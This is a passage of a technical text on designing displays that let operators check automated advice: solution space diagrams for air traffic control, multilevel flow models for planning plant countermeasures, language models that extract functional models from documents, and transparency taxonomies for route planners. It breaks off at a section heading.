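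## Designing a display that ties advice to its grounds

A designer can use an abstraction hierarchy to work out what a display should contain, but not what it should look like. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out three principles of ecological interface design for this next step in *Ecological Interface Design: Theoretical Foundations*, but the principles do not prescribe a type of picture. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) is by a contributor to the approach, who considers the title's question impossible to answer because ecological design is a process of exploring a work domain in the hope of finding a useful representation.

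### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen divided human behaviour at work into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like a practised driver's steering. Rule-based behaviour is a familiar response to a familiar cue, as when a controller sees two aircraft converging and turns the one behind. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from a model of how the system works, which people must do when no skill or rule fits.

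Using skills and rules is fast and takes little effort, while reasoning is slow and sometimes goes badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. Judgements by eye clustered around the right answer. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the standard deviation of the arithmetic answers was over ten times as large. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that a display should not force people to reason harder than the task requires, and should support them when they do have to reason.

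For skill-based behaviour, their principle is that operators should be able to act directly on the display, and that the displayed information should combine into larger units as the operator's movements do. A display can follow this principle by showing the recommended action as a position of the object that the operator moves by hand. A controller who thinks a recommended turn is slightly too small can then drag the aircraft's displayed velocity a little further, instead of rejecting the advice and starting again in another window.

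The principle for rule-based behaviour is to keep a consistent one-to-one match between the constraints of the work domain and the cues on the display. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the danger of a poor match with the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there judged the amount of water in the reactor's cooling circuit from the level in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the circuit. This worked while the circuit was in its usual state. Once the coolant began to boil, the level no longer indicated the amount of water, but the operators kept using it.

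A recommendation can become a cue of this kind. If a program marks its advice in green and the advice is nearly always good, operators will learn that green means safe, even though the mark looks the same when the advice is wrong. The display should show the recommended action in a neutral colour on top of the constraints, so that operators judge its safety by its position relative to them rather than by the mark itself.

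To support knowledge-based behaviour, the display should show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep the whole network of causes in their heads. It should use means-ends links to connect each recommendation up to the purpose it serves and down to the equipment and measurements it depends on.

Operators tend to neglect whatever the display leaves out. When Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues gave people diagrams of possible faults with some categories missing, both novices and technical experts underestimated the missing ones. Telling people to consider faults outside the diagram reduced the effect but did not remove it. Vicente and Rasmussen also cite a study of management decisions in which people with a deliberately incomplete decision tree did worse than people with no diagram. So if an adviser and its display both leave out thunderstorms, a printed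 reminder that weather is not included will help only partly.

Vicente and Rasmussen argued mostly from other researchers' experiments, and their own first evaluation covered only the knowledge-based principle. Designers have also applied the method selectively. *Ecological interface design two decades on* (McIlroy and Stanton, 2015) reviewed published applications and found that 40% of them did not cite the division into skills, rules and knowledge. A good or bad result with a display that its designers call ecological may therefore reveal little about these three principles.

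### Constructing the solution space diagram

The solution space diagram applies these principles to keeping aircraft apart. It shows the headings and speeds available to one aircraft and blocks out those that lead to a conflict. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2017), describe how their group at Delft developed it, first for pilots and later for air traffic controllers. The Battenberg course indicator, a similar device for ships, dates from 1892.

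The diagram starts with the protected zone around each aircraft, which no other aircraft should enter. The zone is a flat disc with a radius of 5 nautical miles that extends 1,000 feet above and below the aircraft. (All miles in this section are nautical.) The simplest version of the diagram assumes that all aircraft stay at one height and fly straight at constant speed, and that any turn or change of speed is instant.

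Suppose a controller is responsible for aircraft A, and aircraft B is d miles away. Whether they come too close depends on A's velocity relative to B,

v_rel = v_A − v_B,

which is how A appears to move to someone sitting in B. From that seat B stands still, and A moves along a straight line. The two will lose separation if this line passes within 5 miles of B. Seen from A, the unsafe directions form a wedge centred on B, with a half-angle of

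α = arcsin(5/d).

The half-angle is 14.5 degrees when B is 20 miles away and 7.2 degrees at 40 miles, so a nearby aircraft blocks a wider range of directions than a distant one.

This wedge applies to relative velocities, but a controller gives A a heading and speed over the ground. Since v_A = v_rel + v_B, shifting the whole wedge by B's velocity converts it to A's own velocities. The shifted wedge is the conflict zone, a triangle that starts at the tip of B's velocity vector and widens in the direction of B. If the tip of A's velocity vector lies inside the triangle, A and B are on course to lose separation, and the controller has to move the tip out to resolve the conflict.

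Two circles around A's position complete the diagram by showing the limits of A's own performance. The inner circle marks the lowest speed A can fly and the outer circle the highest, so the tip of A's velocity vector has to stay between them. All the safe velocities lie between the circles and outside the triangular conflict zones created by other traffic.

### Drawing the advice among the alternatives

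A hypothetical example shows how a recommendation looks on this diagram. Aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots and can fly between 340 and 460 knots. Aircraft B is 40 miles to the north-east, flying west at 400 knots. A's velocity relative to B points straight at B, so the two would collide in just over four minutes.

At 400 knots, the conflict zone covers every heading within 14.4 degrees of A's present course. On that course, it covers every speed from about 310 to 515 knots. This includes all the speeds A can fly, so the controller has to turn the aircraft. A turn of 8 degrees to the right is enough if A also slows to 345 knots.

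An earlier display for pilots made such combined advice hard to check because it showed the headings blocked at the present speed and the speeds blocked on the present heading as separate bands. In this example, 8 degrees right would lie inside the heading band and 345 knots inside the speed band, although making both changes together clears B. Mulder and colleagues report that this contradiction confused pilots and reduced their confidence. The solution space diagram shows the recommended velocity as a single point outside the triangle.

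Now suppose a third aircraft, C, is 12 miles to the east-north-east, flying north at 340 knots. C adds its own conflict zone, which changes the choice:

| Action for A | Closest approach to B | Closest approach to C |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 miles | 11.1 miles |
| Turn 15° right | 5.2 miles | 0.3 miles |
| Turn 8° right, slow to 345 knots | 5.3 miles | 4.2 miles |
| Turn 15° left | 5.2 miles | 12 miles (now moving apart) |

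An adviser that considered only B might recommend turning 15 degrees right. With C's zone on the diagram, the controller would see that the recommended point lies inside it and reject the advice. This mistake is realistic, since an analysis that Mulder and colleagues cite found that controllers' responses to earlier alerts caused nearly half of all short-term conflict alerts.

The diagram also helps the controller judge the quality of valid advice, because it shows the alternatives too. A small change in velocity disturbs the flight least, while a velocity close to the direction of the destination avoids a detour. The controller can compare these advantages with the distance between the recommended point and the nearest zone, but the diagram does not show how much weight each should get.

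A plain conflict zone also doesn't distinguish an urgent conflict from a remote one. Turning 15 degrees right would bring A within 5 miles of C in less than four minutes. With the smaller right turn and the lower speed, A would take more than ten minutes to get that close, and it could return to its course after passing B. If the designer includes only conflicts within the next five minutes, the display will show the slower option as free of conflict. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) advise designers to choose the time span that a display will support. They note that ecological displays for vehicles have generally covered one span each, and that nobody has yet designed an integrated display for several.

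The diagram must keep updating while the controller decides. Suppose the adviser recommends the left turn and gives the controller thirty seconds to answer. A and B approach each other at 566 knots, so by then they are only 35.3 miles apart, and the same turn would leave 4.6 miles between them. The advice becomes invalid after about 11 seconds. A live diagram would show the zone widening until it covered the recommended point, but on a frozen one the advice would still look safe at the deadline. A better adviser would base its calculation on the latest moment the controller might issue the instruction. It could recommend 20 degrees left, which still leaves 6.1 miles after thirty seconds.

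### How a false position distorts the diagram

A conflict zone is only as accurate as the position and velocity data used to calculate it. Controllers get aircraft positions from ground radar, but the diagram needs more precise data on speed and direction than radar provides. Aircraft can broadcast these data through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). Several studies have found differences of up to 7.5 miles between the broadcast position and the radar position. Congested radio frequencies, delays and missed updates cause most of these errors, so the reported position usually lags behind the aircraft along its track.

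To see what an error of this size does, assume that the reported position of B is 7.5 miles to one side of its true position, at right angles to the line from A to B. The reported velocity is correct. The centre line of the conflict zone then turns by arctan(7.5/d):

| True distance to B | Half-angle of the true zone | Turn caused by the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 14.5° | 20.6° |
| 40 miles | 7.2° | 10.6° |
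| 50 miles | 5.7° | 8.5° |

At each of these distances, the zone turns by more than its half-angle, so a blocked velocity can look free. Even a velocity that takes A straight into B looks safe, because A's path relative to B would pass 7.5 miles from the false position, 2.5 miles outside the protected zone. On the other side, the diagram blocks velocities that are free. An error of less than 5 miles would also make part of the true zone look free, but not the collision course at its centre.

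An error along B's track has its full effect on the direction of the conflict zone only if B is crossing the line of sight at right angles. If the two aircraft are head-on, the error changes the apparent distance and the width of the zone but does not turn it. The example with B flying west lies in between, so if B's reported position lags 7.5 miles behind, the error across the line of sight is 5.3 miles. A's present velocity would then appear just outside the conflict zone, although A is heading for a collision. An adviser using the same reports would detect no conflict and recommend nothing.

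The controller can discover the error only if the radar screen and the conflict zone get their positions from different sources. The zone then widens in one direction while the radar shows the aircraft in another. If the designer used the broadcast position for both, they would agree but both be wrong, as with the calculated outflow in the tank.

Researchers at Delft calculated how large this mismatch looks at different distances for a 7.5-mile error along the track. They concluded that a controller inspecting the diagram by eye would no longer notice it beyond about 50 miles. At that distance, the simple geometry above gives a turn of 8.5 degrees, still more than the half-angle of the zone, so the error can hide a conflict even when the mismatch is too small to see. Missing the error matters less when aircraft are that far apart, because controllers usually have more time to correct a mistake.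 A medium-sized airliner at cruising speed covers about 40 miles in five minutes. But two such aircraft can approach each other much faster than either is flying, so distance alone is a poor guide to the time left.

### Linking each conflict zone to its aircraft

To check for a mismatch, the controller has to know which aircraft each zone belongs to, and the zone's shape already contains this information. Its centre line runs parallel to the line from the controlled aircraft to the neighbour, its width indicates how close the neighbour is, and its point marks the neighbour's heading and speed. These features are implicit means-ends links, because the controller has to work out which aircraft causes each constraint on the diagram.

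Matching conflict zones to aircraft is easy with two aircraft but harder with ten, because the zones overlap and some hide others. The designer can make the links explicit, so that clicking a conflict zone highlights the aircraft blocking those velocities on the radar screen. Pointing at an aircraft highlights its zone, which shows how it limits the available choices. A controller who doubts a recommendation can click the zones next to the recommended point and check only the aircraft that limit it. Researchers at Delft later tested these links with people judging automated advice.

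When the controller clicks a misplaced zone, the correct aircraft lights up, but it lies in a direction that does not fit the zone. The links do not correct the data, so the controller still has to notice this mismatch and understand what it means. A designer could add a line from the zone's reported position to the radar position. The controller would then see a gap instead of having to compare two angles, even at distances where the difference in angle is too small to see.

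Experiments with power plant displays give some reason to expect that such links help. Burns (2000) compared three ecological displays for a simulation of an industry-scale conventional power plant. All three were based on an abstraction hierarchy, but they differed in how closely they connected related information from different levels. One display placed related items close together on the screen but did not let people see them in quick succession. Another let people see them in quick succession but placed them further apart. The most integrated display placed them close together and let people see them in quick succession.

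In Burns's study, people detected faults fastest with a less integrated display but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one, although it contained no more data than the others. This is possibly because a single abnormal value stands out better when little surrounds it, while finding the cause requires comparing several values. The results suggest that a display for checking advice should keep the warning sign simple and let the operator open the connected information around it. Burns did not test that combination, and the participants diagnosed plant faults without a machine's recommendation to judge.

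Ham and Yoon (2001), in *The effects of presenting functionally abstracted information in fault diagnosis tasks*, compared the content of three displays for a simulated cooling system of a nuclear power plant. People performed significantly better with the display that explicitly linked the plant's general functions, such as moving heat, to the physical balances above them. Their earlier paper, *The effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted information in process control tasks* (2000), reported three experiments covering both fault diagnosis and normal operation. Information about functions improved performance, and people used it more effectively when the display showed how the levels were connected.

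These experiments kept graphics simple so that attractive or clever visuals could not account for the benefit. This strengthens the results as evidence for explicit links but weakens them as evidence for a complete ecological display, which relies on graphics to make constraints visible. Ham, Yoon and Han (2008), in *Experimental study on the effects of visualized functionally abstracted information*, accepted that visual form also matters and went on to study it. Together with Burns's experiment, the results support connecting levels on the screen, but they do not establish that the particular links of the solution space diagram help a controller catch bad advice.

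### What fifteen controllers made of a prototype

The Delft master's thesis *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments* describes a prototype that adds visual explanations and interactive elements to a radar display, so that controllers can see what an automated agent plans to do and why. Fifteen active controllers from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre tried it, and the visual explanations let them understand the automation's plans and reasoning.

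The traffic in the test did not move, so the test could not show whether controllers would understand an explanation before the advice expired. Controllers also could not watch advice become invalid, as the left turn does in the example above. It is also easier to understand a plan than to discover that it rests on a false position, because a clear explanation can be consistent with wrong data. The thesis calls for research in dynamic, real-time scenarios.

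Controllers' evaluations of the prototype correlated significantly with their attitudes towards new technology, so they may partly reflect general enthusiasm or scepticism rather than a response to this design. The two are hard to separate with fifteen people. A test of which wrong recommendations controllers reject would depend less on whether they like new tools.

### Clutter, training and domains without clear laws

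A solution space diagram for a busy sector can look like a mess of overlapping triangles, and its designers expect this objection to some extent. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014) discusses usability concerns and misconceptions about the approach. Mulder and colleagues, citing that paper, say it is a misconception that an ecological interface is simple, easy to use and able to turn novices into experts quickly. The display is for complex work, so a complex situation produces a complex picture. If the triangles leave almost no free space, the controller has few options, and a tidier display would hide this.

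This reply justifies complexity that comes from the traffic, but not every line on the screen. If the controller will have handed over or redirected an aircraft long before any conflict, showing its conflict zone adds clutter without helping the decision. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of time, because a controller with thirty seconds may be unable to use a diagram that would be clear in three minutes. Designers can show the diagram only for the aircraft that a recommendation concerns, limit how far ahead it looks, and dim the zones that do not border the recommended point. They should keep the dimmed zones visible, though, because people readily neglect what a diagram leaves out.

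Existing equipment adds to the clutter. As van Paassen and colleagues point out, instruments and training in aviation are so standardised that a new display must at first supplement the old ones and match their format. The solution space diagram therefore appears as an overlay on a screen that is already full. A designer who tests it on an empty simulator screen will underestimate the clutter.

Mulder and colleagues write that experts make ecological interfaces for other experts, so controllers need training to use them. They have to learn why a triangle's point marks a velocity when everything else on the screen marks a place. A controller who doesn't know this can still follow the rule of staying out of the triangles, which works as long as the data are right but doesn't help when a triangle is misplaced. Training to check advice therefore has to include false data as well as practice in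 finding free space.

Whether a few extra days of training are acceptable depends on who will use the display. Controllers and plant operators train for years and use the same equipment every day, so the extra time may be reasonable. Designers of a program that advises occasional users cannot rely on such training, and explaining that the screen is complex because the world is complex will not help those users.

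A harder objection to answer is that many domains have no physical laws to display, such as the mass and energy balances in DURESS. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged in 1992 that nobody had systematically tested their principles outside process control. They argued that the source of a constraint doesn't matter as long as the designer can describe it and make it visible. Their early evidence included a library information system that users liked very much, but they considered such evidence too weak to generalise from.

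In air traffic control, the physics of flight describe how one aircraft moves, but Mulder and colleagues found them of little help in describing how two aircraft stay apart. The group spent several years on the problem and ran many computer simulations of approaching aircraft before settling on relative motion as the central idea. They call the result their own "meaningful physics". It includes a 5-mile limit, which is a rule people made, but the geometry that turns this rule into a triangle is as fixed as the conservation of mass. If an authority changed the limit to 3 miles, the same construction would produce narrower triangles.

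In *The ecological approach to interface design*, Wong, Sallis and O'Hare applied the abstraction hierarchy to what they call intentional domains, where people's goals and decisions shape the work more than physical causes do. Some constraints in these domains are still firm enough to draw. For example, a diagram can show a railway dispatcher that two trains would need the same track at the same time. But the dispatcher may break a promise to hold a connecting train for late passengers if there is a good reason, and a diagram can't determine when that is justified. A display can show which promises a recommended rerouting would break and how many passengers each one affects. It should mark these promises, like separation rules, as limits that somebody chose.

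Borst and colleagues expected the word "ecological" to become increasingly redundant as designers concentrate on supporting "productive thinking". Designers would then judge an advice display by whether an operator can find the reason to accept or reject a recommendation. A plain list of broken connections might help the dispatcher find that reason better than any diagram, if each entry leads to the train, the track and the rule behind it.

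## Deriving reasons for an action from a functional model of the plant

A display can link a recommendation to its purpose and equipment only if those links have already been worked out. A program that uses means-ends analysis finds its recommendation by searching a map of the plant's goals, functions and equipment. It produces the links along the way because they are the steps of the search.

The program starts from a goal that the plant is failing to meet or will soon fail to meet. It looks up the function that serves this goal, then searches for equipment that could restore the function, excluding anything that is broken, under maintenance or without power. Equipment also requires certain conditions to operate, such as water at a pump's inlet, so each unmet condition becomes a new goal and the program repeats the search. Finally, it traces the effects of the proposed action through the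 functional model to check whether the action would interfere with another goal.

To support such planning, Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted a library of procedures filed by the function each one restores rather than by event. They thought the expert systems of their time would probably be more reliable at ranking possible actions than at diagnosing faults.

An abstraction hierarchy records why a pump is there and what it needs, but usually not how the rest of the plant changes when the pump slows down. A program needs those effects described in a form it can compute with.

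### Flows and functions

Morten Lind, in *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control*, proposed a notation that meets this need. Multilevel flow modelling describes a plant as flows of mass and energy on several levels, and Lind intended it partly as a basis for computer support for operators. Each flow consists of a few standard functions:

| Function | What it does | Example |
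|---|---|---|
| Source | Supplies mass or energy | A water basin |
| Transport | Moves it from one place to another | A running pump |
| Storage | Accumulates it | A tank |
| Barrier | Prevents a flow | A closed valve |
| Balance | Joins or divides flows without storing anything | A pipe junction |
| Sink | Receives what leaves the system | A drain |

Influence relations connect the functions within a flow and show how a change in one affects the next. Means-ends relations, as in the abstraction hierarchy, connect a flow to the goal or higher function it serves.

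Each function is in one of a few qualitative states. A transport has high, low or no flow, and a storage has a high or low volume. Rules attached to the relations determine how a state spreads. *Planning of alternative countermeasures for a station blackout* (Song and Gofuku, 2018) gives several of these rules. For example, a high flow into a storage raises its volume, and a high flow out lowers it. Some rules work in only one direction. Losing a function can make a goal fail, but the goal's failure does not change the function.

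A program applies the rules forwards to predict consequences and backwards to find possible causes. *Translating MFM into FOL* (2018) rewrites flow models in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, as a basis for planning plant operations. Its introductory example is only a faucet connected to a pipe.

### From lost cooling flow to a standby pump

A hypothetical plant shows the whole search. A vessel holds 10,000 kg of a water-like liquid at 70 °C. A reaction inside it releases 840 kW of heat, and the liquid must stay below 85 °C. Pump A draws 10 kg of water a second from a basin at 20 °C and sends it through a heat exchanger, where it warms to 40 °C. Pump B is on standby with its inlet valve closed. When running, it draws from the same basin and feeds into pump A's pipe before the exchanger. It is also the reserve pump for a second vessel.

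The model has one flow for water and one for heat:

water: basin → pump A or pump B → junction → exchanger → drain

heat: reaction → liquid in the vessel → exchanger → cooling water

A means-ends relation joins the two, because the flow of water through the exchanger is the means of removing heat from the vessel.

If pump A stops, the rules predict that no water will pass through the exchanger, no heat will leave the vessel and the heat stored in the liquid will rise, which threatens the temperature goal. The rules do not predict how soon this will happen, so someone has to calculate it from the energy balance. The liquid warms by 840 / (10,000 × 4.2), or 0.02 °C a second, and reaches its limit after twelve and a half minutes.

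Now suppose that the flow meter in front of the exchanger reads zero. Working backwards, the program finds several explanations, and starting pump B helps in only one of them:

| Possible cause | Pressure after pump A | Basin level | Would pump B help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A has stopped | Low | Normal | Yes |
| The basin is empty | Low | Low | No, it would run dry |
| The exchanger is blocked | Above normal | Normal | No, its water could not get through either |
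| The flow meter is stuck at zero | Normal | Normal | No, the vessel is already getting enough water |

The pressure is low and the basin level is normal, so the program concludes that pump A has stopped. It then searches for another way to move water through the exchanger and finds pump B, which is available but has no water at its inlet while the valve is closed. The program therefore recommends opening the valve and then starting pump B. It also traces the effects of this action and finds that the second vessel will lose its reserve.

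The display can now answer the operator's questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why this action? | Pump A has stopped, so the exchanger is getting no water. The vessel is heating up and must stay below 85 °C. |
| How does it work? | Opening the valve lets basin water reach pump B, which sends it through the exchanger and removes heat from the vessel. |
| What else could serve the goal? | Reducing the feed would slow the reaction and release less heat, but it would also cut production. Pump A is unavailable until someone finds out why it stopped. |
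| What would make the advice wrong? | An empty basin, a blocked exchanger or a false flow reading. The basin level and the pressure after pump A rule these out if both gauges are correct. The advice is also wrong if pump B delivers too little water or the second vessel needs it now. |

The program finds the first two answers by following the model's relations up and down, and finds the alternatives in the other branches of its search. To show what would make the advice wrong, it must also store the causes it rejected and the measurement that ruled out each one. A program that stores only its final plan cannot give this last answer, the one an operator most needs to check the advice.

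### Planning countermeasures for a reactor without power

Song and Gofuku applied this kind of search to a model of a boiling water reactor of the same type as Units 2 to 5 at Fukushima Daiichi. In their scenario, the reactor has shut down but lost both grid power and its emergency diesel generators. They assumed that the two steam-driven water injection systems had also failed, so operators would have no working system designed to cool the core.

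For each function, the program stores the neighbouring functions, the present state, whether the function is available, the component that performs it, the possible operation on that component, and the condition for that operation. It starts from the goal of moving more heat out of the core. Adding water to the reactor vessel would achieve this, so the program selects the low-pressure injection valve. This valve needs a water supply, so the program adds the valve and pump of the make-up water system. The reactor's pressure also has to fall before the water can enter, so the program adds opening the safety relief valves. The program finds each operation before the conditions it depends on, so it reverses the order to produce the procedure: open the relief valves, start the make-up pump, open the make-up valve, open the injection valve.

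The program generated five procedures, four of which inject water from the make-up or fire protection system through one of two routes. Both systems were designed for other purposes, but the procedures are realistic, since workers at Fukushima used the fire protection system to inject water into the core. Song and Gofuku already knew of that remedy and had put the connecting pipes in the model, so the result is weak evidence that the program would discover a remedy nobody had thought of.

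The fifth procedure consists only of opening the relief valves. This removes some heat, but it also lets steam out of the reactor without replacing the water. Song and Gofuku's model includes a goal of maintaining the water level, but they had marked that goal as invalid, along with the other goals for normal operation. They acknowledge that their search looks for positive effects and leaves the decision-maker to evaluate the negative ones. If the water-level goal had still been active, a forward trace from the open valves could have revealed the problem.

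This work demonstrates that the method can produce procedures, but Song and Gofuku report no trial with operators and no simulation of how the reactor would respond. Their scenario is also milder than the accident at Fukushima, because it assumes that direct-current power for the controls and the diesels for the make-up and fire protection systems still work. The procedures also leave out detail, because the model treats starting a pump as a single operation with one condition, whereas operators may have to coordinate several operations.

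Similar methods cover other situations in which written instructions don't fully tell operators what to do. *Model-based and rule-based synthesis of operating procedures* deals with severe accidents, where guidelines give high-level actions but operators still have to find the equipment to carry them out. The method combines a flow model with rules to build procedures from the plant resources that remain. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Rule-Based Approach for Planning Counter-Actions with Multilevel Flow Modeling*, propose support for operators when no existing procedure fits the state of the plant.

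### Joining functional models to language models

Building the model is a large part of the work. Lind (2017) points out that engineers often do not write down their intentions, and he considers two general strategies for building flow models inefficient and prone to error. He proposes libraries of ready-made models for common process units, drawn from engineering documents.

In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) instead had a large language model extract the functional model from the documents. They used dynamic master logic, a related notation that links goals to functions and components through AND and OR gates. A function needs every item below an AND gate but only one below an OR gate. Their test case was the system that injects cooling water at low pressure at Millstone Point Unit 1, a decommissioned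 boiling water reactor.

Once the functional model exists, the language model interprets the operator's question and calls a conventional program, which does the reasoning by following the functional model's links and gates. When asked what happens if a heat exchanger's inlet and outlet valves both fail, the system traced the effect from the flow through the exchanger up to the goal of preventing core damage. When asked how to set up a path for drawing in water, it listed the combinations of valves that would do so. Leaving the reasoning to the program keeps the language model from inventing a chain of causes, but any error in the extracted functional model still carries through to the answer.

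Marandi and colleagues measured those errors by comparing the models extracted in five runs with a reference model. All five runs reproduced the goals, functions and subfunctions perfectly, but each missed about one to three components. The runs did worst on the links between subfunctions and components, finding 95% to 98% of the links and getting 89% to 96% of the gates right.

A wrong gate can matter more than these percentages suggest. Water passes through the exchanger only if both its valves are open. If the model recorded them as alternatives, the program would report that one open valve was enough, and its explanation would not indicate any uncertainty.

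The researchers also combined the results into an "integrity score", which multiplies average accuracy by a penalty for omissions. The mean was 90.4 when the language model expanded one item at a time and 86.4 when it expanded fifteen together. The score depends partly on the constants chosen for the penalty, so a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of the functional model is right. Changing one constant from 0.4 to 0.6 raised the mean from 86.5 to 90.7 for the same set of models, those built five items at a time.

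These numbers measure how well a program can copy the structure of a reference model. Marandi and colleagues say that comparing the success paths the two models produce would be a stronger test, but they did not do this. Their sample questions and answers are a demonstration that did not involve operators. They estimate that the method cuts the work from several months to a few days, based on limited practical experience rather than a controlled comparison. Experts would still have to review the result.

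Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes a similar arrangement for PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses plant faults. PRO-AID works from residuals, the differences between sensor measurements and a model's predictions. A language model puts the results in context for the operator and can query a separate store of plant knowledge when the operator asks for more.

Functional models can also screen explanations produced by other methods. In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, Li and Groth (2026) describe a concept by Shin and colleagues, who used a flow model to filter a learned program's explanations so that the causes shown to operators fit the physical process. Li and Groth note that such research still has gaps in assessing usability and covering different operating modes.

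### When the model no longer fits the plant

Plants change after engineers model them. Larsson, Ahnlund and colleagues (2004) point out that causal relations in a system can depend on construction details and vary over time. For example, opening a valve may raise the flow one day but not the next if someone has closed another valve further along the pipe. Marandi and colleagues also accept that a model extracted from documents is a snapshot. A program therefore needs current valve positions and maintenance records as well as the original drawings.

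Even an accurate model may be too coarse to settle whether an action is sufficient. In the cooling example, suppose that pump B is worn and delivers only 3 kg/s. A flow model would register that water is moving again, but not whether this is enough. The cooling water cannot leave the exchanger hotter than the liquid in the vessel. At the 85 °C limit, it could therefore remove at most

3 × 4.2 × (85 − 20) = 819 kW,

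which is less than the 840 kW that the reaction releases. The liquid would pass its limit even with a perfect exchanger, though more slowly than without any cooling. Song and Gofuku recognise this limit of qualitative models and expect that other techniques will have to supply the quantities, such as how long the water in a tank will last. A simulation or a simple energy balance can do this before the program displays its advice.

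### When advice and explanation share a fault

The explanation in the cooling example is faithful because it describes the steps by which the program reached its advice, but it can still be false. Suppose pump A is running normally, but the flow meter and the pressure gauge share a signal cabinet that has lost power, so both readings drop to the bottom of their scales. The program concludes that pump A has stopped and recommends pump B. Its explanation agrees with the advice because both depend on the same two readings. A language model's review of the explanation would add nothing if the model consulted the same data.

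Li and Groth similarly distinguish plausible explanations from valid ones. An explanation may follow a coherent path through familiar variables and still have no connection to what is physically happening. They wrote mainly about learned models, but a functional model with false inputs can mislead an operator in the same way.

The usual remedy is to validate the sensors before the search starts, using cross-checks and balances like those Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed. PRO-AID's residuals serve a similar purpose. Nuclear Engineering International notes that a program may need a statistical test to determine whether a residual exceeds measurement noise.

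In the example, the vessel's temperature is such a test if its sensor does not depend on the failed cabinet. Without cooling, the liquid should warm by 1.2 °C a minute, from 70 °C to 73.6 °C after three minutes. If the temperature is still 70 °C by then, the exchanger must be getting water and the advice is wrong. The explanation is useful in this case even though it is false, because it includes a claim the operator can check, that the vessel is heating up. A display could show the measured temperature next to the predicted one and mark the sensors the program used to reach its conclusion.

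Validating sensors does not reveal errors in the model of the plant. Suppose engineers moved pump B's outlet pipe last year so that it joins the main line beyond the exchanger, but the model still shows the old route. Even if every sensor is correct, the program will still recommend a pump that cannot cool the vessel. A simulation built from the same drawings would contain the same error. The operator would discover it only after starting the pump, when the flow through the exchanger stayed at zero, so the advice should state what reading to expect and how soon. Running the pump after the pipework changed and checking the flow through the exchanger would have exposed the error before anyone needed the pump.

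## Explaining advice from planning algorithms and learned models

An operator can follow the reasons for starting pump B because the program searched through goals, functions and equipment, terms the operator also uses. Many other programs don't use these terms. A route planner may compare thousands of paths by a numerical score, and a learned model computes advice from its inputs using numbers set during training. A map of the process still shows whether the recommended action is feasible, but not why the program preferred it to other feasible actions.

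Suppose a drone has to carry medical supplies between two hospitals on opposite sides of an airport while an airliner is coming in to land. The drone must stay at least 1 km from the airliner. A planner recommends passing west of the runway, which takes 450 seconds and brings the drone within 1.1 km of the airliner. Passing east would take 480 seconds and keep them at least 2.5 km apart. A map would show that both routes are feasible. The planner chose west because it minimizes flight time and gives no weight to separation beyond 1 km. An operator who expects strong gusts might prefer the wider margin, even though the flight would take 30 seconds longer.

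Many route planners are versions of an algorithm called A*. It extends possible paths from the start, point by point, and for each point n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the time needed to reach the point and h is an estimate of the time from there to the destination, which must never be too high. The planner always continues from the point with the lowest f. If a point on the eastern route is 200 seconds from the start and at least 280 seconds from the destination, its f is 480. The planner will therefore complete the 450-second western route without going any further along the eastern one. This comparison explains the choice, but the planner makes thousands like it. A neural network usually leaves no such list of comparisons at all.

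### Operational, domain and engineering transparency

Transparency means showing the operator what an adviser knows, intends and expects, or how it works inside. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, divide it into three kinds. Operational transparency covers the proposed action, its purpose and its expected results. Engineering transparency covers the program's inner workings. Domain transparency connects them by showing the constraints on both the action and the search for it, as an ecological interface does. The three kinds contain seven categories, and each answers a different question:

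| Kind | Category | Operator's question | Answer for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Solution | What does the program propose? | Pass west of the runway |
| Operational | Purpose | What is the proposal meant to achieve? | The shortest flight that stays 1 km from the airliner |
| Operational | Expected outcomes | What will happen if I accept? | Arrival in 450 seconds, passing the airliner at 1.1 km |
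| Domain | Constraints | What is possible at all? | Routes within battery range, outside no-fly areas and 1 km from the airliner |
| Engineering | Explored solutions | What else did the program consider? | Part of the eastern route, among others |
| Engineering | Cost values | How did the alternatives compare? | 450 seconds for west, at least 480 for east |
| Engineering | Computational process | How did the program search? | The order in which it extended the paths |

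The operator who expects gusts needs both the purpose and the expected outcomes. The operator can learn from the purpose that the planner doesn't count extra distance as a benefit, and from the outcomes how little extra distance there is. With the cost values alone, the western route would look simply better.

Zou and Borst compare their taxonomy with an earlier model by Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, which builds on situation awareness. A person with good situation awareness notices what is happening, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next. Chen's model has a level of transparency for each of these three abilities. Level 1 shows the program's current status, intentions and plans, Level 2 shows its reasoning, and Level 3 shows its projected outcomes.

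Zou and Borst call their operational categories a variant of Chen's model. The match is loose, since Chen's model puts intentions on Level 1 while their taxonomy gives purpose its own category. They also dispute that projected outcomes are a higher level than the rest, and treat them as a different type of information. Their main criticism is that Chen's model doesn't explicitly include the program's internal process, which an operator may need when the program fails. Level 2 already concerns reasoning, which narrows the gap, but a reason such as "this route is faster" would satisfy Level 2 without revealing that the planner never searched half the map.

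The engineering categories come from search algorithms, but a neural network may have no explored solutions to display. Zou and Borst suggest the training data, the training process and the trained model as counterparts for learned models. They acknowledge that this extension still needs validation.

### What forty non-experts learned from watching a search

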